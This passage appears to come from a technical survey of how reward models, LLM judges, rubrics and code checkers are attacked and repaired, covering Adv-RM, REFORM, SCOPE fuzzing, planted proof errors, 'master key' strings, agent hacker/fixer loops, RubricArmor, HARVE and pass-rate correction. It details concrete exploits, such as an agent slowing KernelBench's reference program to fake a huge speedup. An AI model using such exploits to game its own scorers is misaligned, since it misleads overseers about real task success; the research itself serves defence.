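The threshold $T(x)$ is the average score that the target gives to an ordinary model's responses to the same prompt. The constant $C$ is large enough that a response that misses the threshold always gets a lower reward than one that passes it. The attacker therefore has to write responses that pass the target's threshold but get the lowest possible score from the second model.

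Two reward models trained on similar human preferences tend to agree about text that resembles their training examples. On unfamiliar text, their scores depend more on arbitrary details of training, such as the order of the examples, so they disagree more. Because unfamiliar text is often bad, disagreement can be a sign of low quality. Bukharin and colleagues tested this link in a synthetic setting, where a large "gold" reward model defined true quality. The correlation between disagreement and quality was −0.05 among ordinary responses and −0.70 among the attacker's responses. A very large disagreement is therefore a good reason to suspect a response, though small ones are mostly noise.

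The weight $\lambda$ is usually above 1, and Bukharin and colleagues tried values from 8 to 12. Suppose the two models score one response at 5 and 2, and another at 1 and −2. With $\lambda = 1$, both responses earn the attacker 3 points, although both models give the first response a positive score. With $\lambda = 10$, the first earns −15 and the second earns 21. When Bukharin and colleagues weighted the two models equally, the success rate under a strict criterion fell from 93% to 16%, and when they removed the threshold, it fell to zero.

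The strict criterion required the target to rate a response above average while the gold model rated it at least 1.96 standard deviations below average. Adv-RM succeeded every time on test prompts. Replacing words with synonyms, rewriting the response in another style, and borrowing a response from a different prompt never succeeded. Under a looser criterion, which only required the two models to rank a pair of responses in opposite orders, synonym replacement succeeded 18.8% of the time.

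They then attacked three leading reward models of 2024. Four people compared 50 pairs of responses per method, without knowing which method had produced which response. The table shows how often the four people, and two LLM judges, agreed that the reward model had scored the worse response higher.

| Target | Best other method, human judges | Adv-RM, human judges | Adv-RM, DeepSeek-R1 | Adv-RM, Llama 405B |
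|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward, 27B | 20% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron, 70B | 24% | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4, 340B | 18% | 79% | 76% | 82% |

The paper's summary gives the success rate as over 80%, which is right for two of the three models and nearly right for the third. The 24% from Llama 405B is more worrying. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the exploits may have fooled the LLM judge too, and a teacher model with that weakness would have accepted most of them as good text. Part of the gap may simply come from the scoring rule, which counted an LLM judge's preference only if it chose the same response in both orders of presentation.

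Each target had its own loophole. One overrated responses that merely repeated the prompt, another tolerated gibberish in the middle of long text, and the third gave high scores to text without punctuation. The attacks transferred weakly or not at all between the models, so a tester has to train a new attacker for each target, which takes 12 hours on 16 A100 processors. The method still misses any bad response that both reward models score highly.

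An ordinary policy may not find these exploits. One of the other methods trained a policy against the target for three times the training length that gave the best results, which is close to what happens when a developer trains too long. People judged only 18% to 24% of its attacks successful. An ordinary policy is not rewarded for lowering the second model's score, so it may never produce the same text. Adv-RM shows what a deliberate search can find, and Bukharin and colleagues add the text it finds to the reward model's training data.

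### Steering each word by the reward model's score

Training an attacker is expensive, and its finds still need labels. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves*, address both problems with a method called REFORM. They start with a model that writes bad responses on purpose, which they obtain by training it on human preferences with every preference reversed. At each position $i$ this model, $\pi_-$, proposes its $k$ most probable next tokens, and the reward model $r$ helps choose among them:

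$$y_i = \arg\max_{v} \left[ r(x, y_{<i}v) + \alpha \log \pi_-(v \mid x, y_{<i}) \right].$$

Here $y_{<i}$ is the text so far and $v$ is a proposed token. The first term favours tokens that raise the reward, and the second, with weight $\alpha$, keeps the text fluent. The result should be a bad response that the reward model likes. If it outscores the good response that people originally preferred, it counts as a false positive. To find false negatives, the method starts from a well-behaved model and picks tokens that lower the reward. (The paper prints a plus sign before the fluency term in that formula as well, which would favour improbable tokens if $\alpha$ is positive. A minus sign is presumably what they meant.)

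The method needs no list of suspected weaknesses, but it runs the reward model on every proposed token. With ten proposals per position, a 200-token response takes 2,000 evaluations. All but the last few evaluations score unfinished text, which reward models are not normally given. Pathmanathan and Huang acknowledge that these scores are an imperfect guide to the final score.

REFORM was tested on reward models built from Mistral 7B, a 2023 model, with two datasets of human preferences about helpfulness and safety. Google's Gemini checked whether the generated responses were good or bad as intended. REFORM beat random edits and a method that prompts for specific attributes at finding false negatives, which are good responses that the reward model underrated. The simpler methods did about as well at finding bad responses that it overrated, so a tester who is mainly worried about these loopholes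 might try random edits first. REFORM also doesn't explain the errors it finds, so somebody still has to work out what they have in common.

### Fuzzing with a small budget of queries

Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion of Review Reliability under Static Evaluation*, built a fuzzer called SCOPE for scorers that reveal only a final score, and used it on language models that review scientific papers. SCOPE rewrites only the abstract and checks whether the paper's rating goes up. As in Su's reformatting test, a change in wording alone should not affect the rating.

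SCOPE has six kinds of rewrite: more technical language, more detail, exaggerated claims, a reordered argument, appeals to values such as safety, and references to how hard the work was. A language model picks the kind that seems to suit the abstract and writes instructions for that paper. If the next rating beats the first attempt's, SCOPE combines the rewrite with another kind. If not, it switches to something different. It rejects any version that strays too far from the original in meaning or fluency, and returns the highest-rated version when the budget runs out.

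Earlier studies used one fixed instruction for each kind of rewrite and concluded that LLM reviewers tend to give rewritten papers lower ratings. Chen and colleagues got the same average result with fixed instructions on 300 conference papers. But when they tried ten versions of each rewrite on 93 of those papers, they found that the fixed instruction had missed 53% to 76% of the papers whose ratings could be raised.

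The next table gives SCOPE's results on three review systems from 2024 and 2025. Each percentage is the share of papers whose best rating rose minus the share whose best rating fell. The paraphrasing method rewords the abstract repeatedly without using any of the six tricks.

| Reviewer | SCOPE, 1 query | SCOPE, 10 queries | Paraphrasing, 10 queries | SCOPE's mean gain after 10 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
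| SEA | +15% | +58% | +42% | 0.74 points |
| OpenReviewer | −6% | +46% | +35% | 0.89 points |
| TreeReview | −4% | +51% | +29% | 0.69 points |

The fuzzer keeps the highest of ten attempts, so much of the rise from one query to ten would occur with any rewrite that moved the ratings at random. The paraphrasing column roughly shows how much. This random movement is also a fault in the reviewer, but it is instability more than a loophole. A policy can learn only from errors that recur, so the gap of 11 to 22 points between SCOPE and paraphrasing is more relevant. On OpenReviewer, the difference in mean gain between SCOPE and paraphrasing was not statistically significant.

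Choosing the kind of rewrite at random worked nearly as well as using SCOPE's rule for switching between kinds. Writing fresh instructions for each paper helped more. This suggests that testers with a small budget would do better to work on varied, well-fitted rewrites before designing a way to choose among them.

### Planting errors in sound proofs

The judges discussed so far are mostly small or at least a year old. In *Learning Strategies To Break Judges*, Shabadi, Naik and colleagues (2026) tested two models that were at the frontier in September 2026, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5, as judges of mathematical proofs. Their method resembles the mutation of arithmetic answers, except that AI agents write the mutants. An agent receives a sound proof and makes 25 attempts to insert a logical error, adjusting later steps to fit the false one. A separate agent confirms that the change invalidates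 the proof. The judge lists every error it can find, and the first agent then finds out whether its error was on the list. Finally, another agent condenses all the attempts into a guide of up to 20,000 characters to the kinds of error the judge tends to miss.

The guide is the useful product because people can read it and it applies to new proofs. On proofs not used to write the guide, Claude Opus 5 was 3.5 times as likely to miss errors produced by attackers with the guide as errors produced by attackers without it. For GPT-5.6-sol, the factor was 1.5. Both judges did best on Olympiad problems and worse on research papers.

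More reasoning helped only partly. Shabadi and colleagues retested each model at a higher reasoning level on 12 errors that had previously fooled it. GPT-5.6-sol still missed about half, and Claude Opus 5 missed all 12, although two of its calls ended without a result. Because the errors were selected this way, these rates do not apply to proofs in general. In each experiment, the same model also acted as the attacker, the judge and the agent that confirmed the errors, and the researchers checked only ten confirmations per model by hand. Still, a substantial share of the errors that fooled one model also fooled the other, so the weaknesses are not all specific to one model.

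The newest judges may therefore reject an answer that is only a bracket but still accept a false step late in a long proof. For a policy that writes proofs, accepting false steps is probably the more dangerous weakness, because ordinary wrong proofs already contain subtle errors.

### Estimating which loopholes a policy will find

A search can return hundreds of exploits, and a developer needs to know which to deal with first. Lyu and colleagues propose a simple estimate, which they call *exposure*:

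$$\text{exposure} = N \cdot p \cdot \text{FPR},$$

where $N$ is the number of responses the policy writes per training step, $p$ is the share of them that contain the exploit, and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate for it. In their runs $N$ was 256. An exploit that appears in 4% of responses and works 60% of the time earns about 6.1 rewards per step. One that works 95% of the time but appears in 0.3% of responses earns only 0.7, so the policy should learn the first one sooner.

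Policies began exploiting the judge in 12 of 36 training runs. The first exploit to take hold had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest false-positive rate in only six. No exploit with an exposure below 1.92 took hold in these runs. Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where honest successes are rare.

The researchers had to plant the exploits, though, because their 1.5-billion-parameter policy had produced only 19 responses from the 14 classes in 174,760 attempts. They added examples to its training data before the runs began. Control runs without planted examples showed no exploitation within 300 steps, but larger policies or longer runs could behave differently. Exposure is a good way to decide which loopholes to repair first, but known loopholes with low exposure are still worth repairing. In some later runs, exploits with exposures of only 0.89 to 1.46 took over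 after another exploit had spread, because the judge accepted them more often.

### Choosing a search method

The methods differ most in what they need from the scorer and in how closely their finds resemble a policy's own output.

| Method | What the tester needs | Cost | Would a policy write such text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published exploits | Verdicts | One call per string and question | Rarely at first |
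| Likely continuations | Logits | 30–40 minutes on one A100 per judge and dataset | Plausibly, but the tester should count |
| Trained attacker | Scores from the target and a second reward model | 192 A100-hours per target | Sometimes; ordinary training found far fewer |
| Steered decoding | Scores for unfinished text, and a model that writes bad responses | Several scorer calls per token | Uncertain; the text is fluent, but the scorer helped pick the words |
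| Budgeted fuzzing | Final scores | About ten calls per text | Yes, it is ordinary prose |
| Planted errors | Written reviews | 25 attempts per proof, with several agent calls each | Yes, wrong proofs contain similar errors |

For a yes/no judge with open weights, searching likely continuations is the natural first step, with the strings tested both as whole responses and as additions to wrong ones. For a reward model, random edits come first, then steered decoding, and also a trained attacker if the model will provide the reward for a long and expensive training run. Budgeted fuzzing suits a commercial judge that returns only a score. Exploits found on an open model may also work on a closed one. Li and colleagues inserted strings found with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model into bad responses, then scored them with a 70-billion-parameter reward model from the same family. The share scoring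 at least 4 out of 5 rose from 38% to 81%, although the higher figure averages only the best string of each length. For a judge of long proofs or arguments, planted errors are the most relevant test.

All of these methods produce false alarms, so the tester has to check a sample of the finds. Using a second LLM judge for this is cheap but not sufficient. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares safety judges with human labels on 6,442 responses and finds that, under attack, the judges did little better than chance. One popular attack, which samples many responses and keeps the one the judge rates most harmful, exploited the judge's errors more than the attacked model's weaknesses. *ARES* (2026), the repair method mentioned earlier, has a better safeguard. Three security researchers labeled 100 of the finds, and a second judge model rescored the same 100. The two models agreed on 97% to 98%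 of the labels, but two models can make the same mistakes, which only the human labels can reveal.

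## Repairing a scorer without rejecting good answers

Once a tester has confirmed a set of exploits, the developer can change the scorer to reject them. This change can easily go too far, since a scorer that rejects everything blocks every exploit but is useless. A repair succeeds only if good answers still pass, so the developer also needs to test the scorer on a set of good answers.

### What a rejected good answer costs

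Gupta and Joshi explain that the quantity $J = 1 - \text{FPR} - \text{FNR}$ scales the training signal, which makes it a simple way to weigh the two kinds of error. Suppose a judge accepts 30% of bad answers and rejects 10% of good ones, so $J = 0.60$. A repair that lowers the false positive rate to 5% but raises the false negative rate to 35% leaves $J$ at 0.60. If the repaired judge rejects everything, $J = 1 - 0 - 1 = 0$, and the policy learns nothing.

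The GPT-4o judge showed that $J$ can be misleading when errors are repeatable. Egashira and colleagues also built false negatives into their arithmetic checker. The most extreme version gave no reward to correct answers in English, so at first it rejected nearly all correct answers. One model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic, though later than with a perfect checker. Some of the repeatable false positives, however, made training collapse.

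During training, an overly strict repair may do less harm than the loophole it closes, provided the policy can learn to give good answers in a form the scorer accepts. But the policy may pick up odd habits in doing so, and if the scorer rejects every good answer in some subject, the policy can't learn that subject. Strictness is harder to justify when ranking finished systems, because they can't adapt to the scorer.

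Some checkers reject many good answers even before anyone repairs them. *TinyV* (2025) examined responses to mathematics problems that one rule-based checker had marked wrong, and found that 38.5% of them were correct. This figure is a share of the rejections, not a false-negative rate. The main cause of these errors was ordinary language in the response or the reference answer. In mathematics, good answers for testing a repair are easy to produce by making harmless rewrites of reference answers, as Xin did. In other fields, somebody has to collect a varied set of them.

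### Repairing code

Zhong and colleagues automate the repair of code checkers with three AI agents. The *hacker* tries to get full marks without doing the task. The *fixer* studies a successful attempt and edits a copy of the checker to reject it. The *solver* then attempts the task honestly under the edited checker. The loop keeps the edit if the solver passes; otherwise it discards the edit and shows the fixer what went wrong. The loop ends when the hacker fails three times in a row or after ten rounds of attack.

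They also let the hacker read the checker's code and let fixers working on different tasks share repairs. Reading the code uncovered exploits that are hard to find without it. The task in KernelBench, one of their two test cases, is to write GPU programs that produce the right output quickly. Its checker calculates speedup by dividing the running time of a reference program by that of the submitted one. One hacker slowed down the reference program and got a reported speedup of 93,862 times. In 49 attempts on the same task without access to the code, a stronger model never tried this.

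The agents in the loop all ran on Gemini 3 Flash. To test the repaired KernelBench checker, Zhong and colleagues collected 15 exploit strategies published by others and had the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro carry them out 133 times. The repairs cut their success rate from 62% to 0%. The success rate also fell from 76% to 0% for attacks that Gemini 3.1 Pro devised itself, and from 61% to 0% for those devised by Claude Opus 4.7. When the hacker couldn't read the code and the fixers couldn't share repairs, the loop stopped after two iterations and 52% of the published exploits still worked.

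One repair to KernelBench, however, made the scorer reject good answers. It disabled a Python module that `load_inline` needs, so programs that used `load_inline` failed. This function is the standard way to add custom GPU code in the PyTorch library, and the task instructions demonstrate it. The loop kept the repair because Zhong and colleagues, to save effort, had replaced the solver with a fixed reference solution, which never calls `load_inline` and therefore still passed.

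| KernelBench checker | Published exploits accepted | Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest solutions accepted | Claude Opus 4.7's honest solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 98% | 90% |
| Iteration 5, raw | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Iteration 5, relaxed | 41% | 98% | 92% |
| Iteration 11, raw | 0% | 94% | 22% |
| Final, raw | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Final, relaxed | 0% | 98% | 92% |

The "relaxed" rows show the checker after one more repair, in which Zhong and colleagues gave the fixer an honest solution that the checker had rejected and asked for the smallest edit that would let it pass. The final checker's 0% exploit success rate is therefore a real achievement, but the loop alone produced a checker that rejected every honest solution in the test.

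At iteration 5, the raw checker seemed to stop nearly all the published exploits. After the fixer relaxed it, 41% of them worked again, so most of the apparent protection had come from rejecting almost any program. A developer who looked only at the exploits would have greatly overestimated how well the checker worked.

At iteration 11, a fixer happened to test its work with a solution that used `load_inline`, saw it fail and narrowed the repair. Most of Gemini's solutions then passed again. Most of Opus's still failed, because Opus tended to manage its own connection to NVIDIA's matrix library and a different repair broke that. Testing with good answers from a single model would have missed this second fault. In the next two iterations, the fixer copied the broader repair back from other tasks, and the scorer again accepted no honest solutions.

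The second test case was 77 tasks from Terminal Bench, in which agents work at a computer's command line, and this time the loop included an AI solver. The success rate of published exploits fell from 50% to 39%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's own attacks fell from 39% to 17%. But the share of Gemini's honest attempts that passed also fell, from 76.1% to 65.2%. In a task about debugging a logistic regression program, the fixer added a test of the program's gradients. This stopped hackers from faking a successful run, but it also rejected honest solutions that added regularization, a common technique against overfitting. Some of the other newly rejected attempts may have been wrong, though Zhong and colleagues attribute the lower pass rate to stricter checkers.

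The acceptance rate for honest attempts minus the rate for attacks is roughly equivalent to $J$. For published exploits, this difference was 26 points both before and after the repairs, so by this measure the repairs did not improve the scorer. For the model's own attacks, it rose from 37 to 49 points. Zhong and colleagues consider these attacks closer to what a policy does in training, since people devised all the published Terminal Bench exploits.

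The solver couldn't prevent the loss because it attempts each repaired task only once. A repair that rules out several good approaches can still pass if the solver happens to choose one that remains. This kind of checker also can't repair some tasks. One such task requires the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, which leaves the same visible result as ordinary deletion.

The loop scores programs and actions, and many of its exploits tamper with the computer that runs the tests. A scorer that only reads text doesn't face those attacks, so the success rates are weak evidence about it. The same procedure can still be used for text, running new good answers from several models through the scorer after each repair and undoing the repair if they fail.

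### Repairing a rubric

A rubric's loopholes are often missing or vague criteria. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a response that says Paris is the capital of France and is in Asia. It gets full marks under a rubric whose only criterion is the correct capital. Before training begins, their method, RubricArmor, alternates between attacking the rubric to look for such gaps and repairing it.

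In the attack, a model writes a response that meets every criterion but has a specific defect. The attack succeeds if a verifier model gives the response full marks and a separate judge confirms that the defect is present and serious. Another model then revises the rubric. RubricArmor accepts the revised rubric $R'$ if

$$s(x, y; R') < 1 \quad \text{and} \quad b = 1,$$

where $s$ is the share of criteria that the exploit $y$ meets on task $x$, and $b = 1$ means that a review model approves the change. The reviewer checks that the new criteria catch the defect and that the other valid criteria are intact. The process stops after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted revision.

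Yang and colleagues measured how often a rubric gives the better of two responses the higher score. Across nine test sets, rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt were right 70.1% of the time, the best competing method 74.0%, and RubricArmor 77.1%. The rubrics hardly grew (from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria on one benchmark), so the gain came more from better criteria than from longer lists. When the team trained three small policies with the rubrics, RubricArmor had the best result on 13 of 15 measures, although some margins were under a point. GPT-4.1 judged the policies' responses and may have loopholes of its own, but RubricArmor's lead held on the measures that correct for length or style.

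Average accuracy fell to 71.7% in a variant where the attacker described possible defects but didn't confirm them by writing a response that had them. On one set of difficult chat comparisons, this variant's accuracy was 69.1%, lower than the 74.7% of the unrepaired rubrics. Yang and colleagues suspect that repairs for unconfirmed defects penalize valid responses. Even the full method never runs a good answer through the revised rubric, and instead relies on the reviewer to notice from the wording that a criterion is too strict.

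In *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) check each new rubric criterion against a good answer as well as an exploit. One copy of a model sees the rubric and writes the exploit, a response that scores highly but is as useless as possible. Another copy writes an honest response without seeing the rubric. A new criterion that awards points is kept only if the honest response meets it and the exploit doesn't, while a new penalty is kept only if it applies to the exploit and not to the honest response.

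One of their tasks is about stroke prevention for an 82-year-old with an irregular heartbeat who has had several falls. The original rubric missed two errors in the exploit. The exploit gave the patient one point for age on a stroke-risk scale that assigns two, and it recommended a reduced dose of a blood thinner without knowing the patient's weight or kidney function. The repaired rubric checks for both errors. The average reward for the policy's responses to this task then fell from 0.94 to 0.48.

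The repairs reduced the exploit's average lead over the honest response from 0.43 to 0.01, but the honest response moved ahead on only a third of the tasks. After the first repair during training, the attacker found a new exploit in 247 of 293 cases (84%). Dai and colleagues still train on these tasks after at most two rounds of repair, and the imperfect repairs seem to help. On HealthBench Professional, a set of medical tasks, adding the attacker to their training method raised the score from 0.506 to 0.533. The baseline scored 0.424, and most of the method's total gain over it came from adjusting the tasks and rubrics as training went on.

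A single honest response is also a limited test, because the model that writes it may make mistakes, and a criterion that fits its particular choices can penalize other good responses. Dai and colleagues had a language model classify 12,147 exploits that arose in training. It found that in 14% of cases a correct answer lost points because the rubric was wrong, was out of date, or required one of several defensible conventions. Stricter wording would only make such a rubric worse. Fixing it requires the right answer from a person or a reliable reference.

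### Retraining on exploits

Developers can repair a reward model or LLM judge by retraining it with exploits labelled as bad, since they can't edit it line by line. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, tried this after one of their training runs collapsed. The policy's responses had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens, and many were just opening phrases such as "Solution", but the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept marking them correct. Zhao and colleagues called such near-empty responses "master keys" and tested ten of them on various judges.

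They started with an existing set of 160,000 responses that Qwen2.5-72B had labelled right or wrong. They took 20,000 of the questions, had GPT-4o-mini write step-by-step solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled it wrong. A typical example is a statement that solving the problem requires finding the mode, median and average. They made sure that none of the ten test strings was in the new data. Then they trained Qwen2.5-7B on the combined 180,000 examples to produce a judge, Master-RM-7B. Comparing it with an earlier judge, trained from the same model on the 160,000 examples alone, shows how much the truncated solutions contributed.

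| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate for any string and dataset | Average on NaturalReasoning | Agreement with humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 12.6% | 31.0% | 15.2% | 0.80 |
| Trained on 160,000 labelled responses | 1.1% | 11.5% | 5.2% | 0.91 |
| Master-RM-7B, with 20,000 truncated solutions added | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.7% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, which labelled the 160,000 | 66.8% | 90.9% | 62.3% | 0.88 |

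The false-positive rates cover the ten strings on five datasets. Agreement is Cohen's kappa on 500 ordinary responses, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect.

Most of the improvement came from the ordinary labelled responses, although the two trained judges also used a different prompt from the untrained one. Adding the truncated solutions removed most of the remaining errors. A few errors remained on NaturalReasoning, a set of open-ended questions from many subjects, where Master-RM-7B accepted a single colon 2.9% of the time. Later searches found other strings that it wrongly accepts.

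All 20,000 new examples were labeled "wrong", which could have taught the judge to reject too many answers, but the evidence suggests that this happened little, if at all. Agreement with humans fell from 0.91 to 0.90. On VerifyBench, a human-labeled test of judges, accuracy fell from 95.0% to 94.5%, and on its harder version it rose from 82.5% to 84.4%. These measures combine both kinds of error, so a decrease in accepted bad answers could mask a small increase in rejected good ones.

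The last row of the table is surprising because the model that labelled the 160,000 responses was itself fooled two times in three. The new judge probably didn't pick up this weakness because the responses were ordinary attempts at an answer, with few near-empty ones. Zhao and colleagues labelled the truncated solutions by rule. If they had used the model's labels for these too, they might have trained the new judge to accept truncated solutions.

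Adv-RM trains attackers to produce whole responses that a reward model overrates, then retrains the reward model on preference pairs. In each pair, the rejected response comes from the attacker, and the preferred one is an ordinary response to the same prompt that the reward model scores above average. Each exploit is therefore paired with an example of what the model should keep rewarding. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 pairs to the original preference data, retrained the reward model from scratch, and trained a new attacker against it. They stopped after two rounds because the new attacker no longer succeeded.

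Policies trained with the repaired reward model kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as those trained with an ordinary one. The repaired model was 84.0% accurate on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, compared with 83.3% for the ordinary one, so it doesn't seem to have lost its ability to recognize good responses. Bukharin and colleagues found a smaller improvement in the policy's peak performance. In their synthetic setting, the main benefit was that training for too long did less damage.

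The whole repair process took 672 A100-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training. Adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the results worse, perhaps because the attacker's responses resemble one another and the reward model overfits to them. A simpler method, which uses responses to unrelated prompts as the rejected examples, came fairly close to the same results without an attacker, but its training runs were less stable.

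Adv-RM labels its retraining pairs based on disagreement between two reward models, and nobody checks the labels. When people examined the attacks on leading reward models, they did not always find the attacker's response worse. If the retraining pairs are about as reliable as those attacks, a few of them train the reward model to lower its scores for acceptable text.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports a similar benefit from adversarial training. Policies trained with the hardened reward models stayed closer to their starting point, and an LLM judge preferred their responses. Those preferences did not differ significantly between medium and high strengths of adversarial training.

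### Editing the reward head

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) repairs reward models without retraining. A typical reward model converts a prompt and response into a long list of numbers, $h$, and calculates the score as a weighted sum, $r = w \cdot h$. HARVE changes only the weights $w$, called the *reward head*, in four steps.

1. Collect pairs of a good response and a "hacked" version of similar length and structure with one flaw, such as a fake authority or a missing caveat. Keep the pairs in which the reward model prefers the hacked version.
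2. For each kind of flaw, average the difference $h_{\text{hacked}} - h_{\text{good}}$ over those pairs. The result is a direction in which responses move when they fool the model.
3. Combine the directions into a matrix $P$ that picks out the part of any vector lying along them.
4. Subtract that part from the reward head, with a strength $\alpha$:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \alpha P w.$$

Suppose $h$ has two numbers, the reward head is $w = (3, 4)$, and the hacking direction is the first axis. A good response with $h = (1, 2)$ scores $3 + 8 = 11$, and a hacked one with $h = (4, 1)$ scores $12 + 4 = 16$. With $\alpha = 1$, the new head is $(0, 4)$, and the scores become 8 and 4, so the good response now ranks higher. But if the first number also reflects some real merit, good responses no longer get credit for it. A code checker can be too restrictive in the same way, but the problem is harder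 to see in a reward head.

A value of $\alpha$ above 1 penalizes the hacking direction. With $\alpha = 1.25$, the head in the example becomes $(-0.75, 4)$. Liu and colleagues chose a separate value for each of eight reward models, all between 1.10 and 2.50.

They report that, on new pairs with the targeted kinds of flaw, the models preferred the good response 21.1 percentage points more often than before, and 13.7 points more often than after the better of two fine-tuning methods. However, the rows of their results table average to gains of 24.0 and 16.6 points. The table also shows that three of the eight models got slightly worse on untargeted kinds of flaw, by 0.4 to 1.9 points, although the paper states that all eight improved.

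To check the models' general ability, Liu and colleagues used the hard section of RM-Bench, which covers chat, code, mathematics and safety. Seven of the eight models improved on average, and the other was nearly unchanged. However, they also consulted RM-Bench when choosing $\alpha$, which makes this evidence weaker than it appears. The averages also hide some losses. One model's accuracy on chat rose from 31.8% to 64.3%, but its accuracy on mathematics fell from 36.2% to 28.9%, so a developer training a policy on mathematics would have been better off without that repair.

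HARVE requires few resources, so it can be repeated whenever a tester finds a new kind of exploit. But it needs access to the reward head, so it doesn't work on closed models or on judges that write out their verdicts. Liu and colleagues also haven't trained a policy with an edited reward model. Because the edit penalizes the hacking direction, a policy might earn extra reward by moving too far the other way. If the targeted flaw was a missing caveat, for example, the policy might learn to fill its answers with caveats.

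## Correcting a cheap scorer's results with a teacher's labels

Repairs rarely remove all of a scorer's errors, but a developer can still estimate a system's average quality by measuring the scorer's errors on a sample and correcting for them. The method has four steps.

1. Run the cheap scorer on every output.
2. Draw a random sample of the outputs, called the *calibration slice*, and have the teacher score those too.
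3. Estimate from the slice how the teacher's scores depend on the cheap ones.
4. Use that relation to correct the average of all the cheap scores, and calculate a margin of error that allows for the limited size of the slice.

The corrected result estimates the average score the teacher would have given, so it includes the teacher's mistakes. The teacher can also be a group of people. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026) calibrated a jury of three language models with 330 scores from panels of medical specialists. The jury then evaluated diagnoses more than 10,000 times, far more than the specialists could have done.

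### Correcting a pass rate

For a pass/fail scorer, let $q$ be the share of outputs that are truly good and $p$ the share that the scorer accepts. Let TPR, the true-positive rate, be the share of good outputs that it accepts, which is 1 − FNR. The accepted outputs consist of good ones and false positives:

$$p = q \cdot \text{TPR} + (1 - q) \cdot \text{FPR}.$$

Solving for $q$ gives the corrected rate:

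$$q = \frac{p - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}.$$

The denominator is the quantity $J$ from earlier sections. Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges.

Suppose a scorer accepts 60% of a system's outputs, and the slice gives TPR = 0.95 and FPR = 0.10. Then $q = (0.60 - 0.10)/(0.95 - 0.10) = 0.59$. The raw rate is close to the corrected rate because the scorer's false accepts and false rejects almost cancel.

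Suppose the developer then trains the system against this scorer, and the system learns an exploit that raises the scorer's false-positive rate to 0.50. If the scorer still accepts 60% of the outputs, the true share of good outputs is $(0.60 - 0.50)/(0.95 - 0.50) = 0.22$. A developer who reuses the old error rates will calculate 0.59 again and miss that the share has fallen by more than half.

Correcting with outdated error rates can also give a less accurate result than not correcting at all. The GPT-4o judge in Su's experiment accepted 31% of the trained model's 150 responses, but about 7% of the 150 contained the right answer. The formula gives a corrected rate of 53% with the error rates from before training (TPR = 7/12 and FPR = 1/138) and 7% with the rates from after training.

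The false-positive rate therefore has to come from the outputs of the system that the developer is measuring, not from a fuzzer's mutants.

### Slice size and margin of error

Three measurements contribute to the uncertainty: the pass rate, on $n$ outputs; the false-positive rate, on the $m_0$ bad outputs in the slice; and the true-positive rate, on the $m_1$ good ones. Lee and colleagues combine them into an approximate variance:

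$$\text{Var}(q) = \frac{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-q)^2\,\frac{\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{m_0} + q^2\,\frac{\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{m_1}}{(\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})^2}.$$

The margin for 95% confidence is 1.96 times the square root of this variance. The method also adjusts slightly for small samples. Because the variance has $J^2$ in its denominator, a poor scorer, which has a small $J$, produces a wide margin even when the developer has thousands of its scores.

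With a poor scorer, it may be better to ignore the cheap scores and report the teacher's pass rate on the slice. Another option is to start from that pass rate and adjust it slightly:

$$q = t + \lambda\,(p - p_{\text{slice}}).$$

Here $t$ is the teacher's pass rate on the slice, and $p_{\text{slice}}$ is the cheap scorer's pass rate on the same outputs. If the slice contains unusually many outputs that the cheap scorer accepts, the adjustment lowers the estimate. The weight $\lambda$ is chosen to minimize the estimate's variance, so it approaches zero when the cheap scores carry little information about the teacher's labels. This method is called *prediction-powered inference*.

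The table compares the estimates for the example above, with 1,000 cheap scores and a random slice of 200 teacher labels.

| Estimate | FPR = 0.10 | FPR = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rate | 0.60 ± 0.03 | 0.60 ± 0.03 |
| Corrected by the formula, with current error rates | 0.59 ± 0.05 | 0.22 ± 0.15 |
| Teacher's pass rate on the slice | 0.59 ± 0.07 | 0.22 ± 0.06 |
| Teacher's pass rate, adjusted by the cheap scores | 0.59 ± 0.04 | 0.22 ± 0.05 |

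The raw rate has the narrowest margin and, after training, the largest error. Once the scorer has become unreliable, the formula is far less precise than the 200 labels alone.

Lee and colleagues work out when the formula beats direct labelling, assuming unlimited cheap scores. If the scorer is equally accurate on good and bad outputs, it must be right at least 85% of the time, and at 85% the formula is better only when about half the outputs are good. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from anonymous models, was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

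A random slice is the simplest choice, but it may contain very few good or very few bad outputs. If the developer can choose how many of each to label, Lee and colleagues recommend a ratio of bad to good of about $(1/p - 1)\sqrt{\text{FPR}/\text{FNR}}$. They suggest estimating the error rates from a pilot of about ten of each. In the example before training, the ratio is 0.94, so an even split is close to ideal. The rule works only when both error rates are small.

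### What to report

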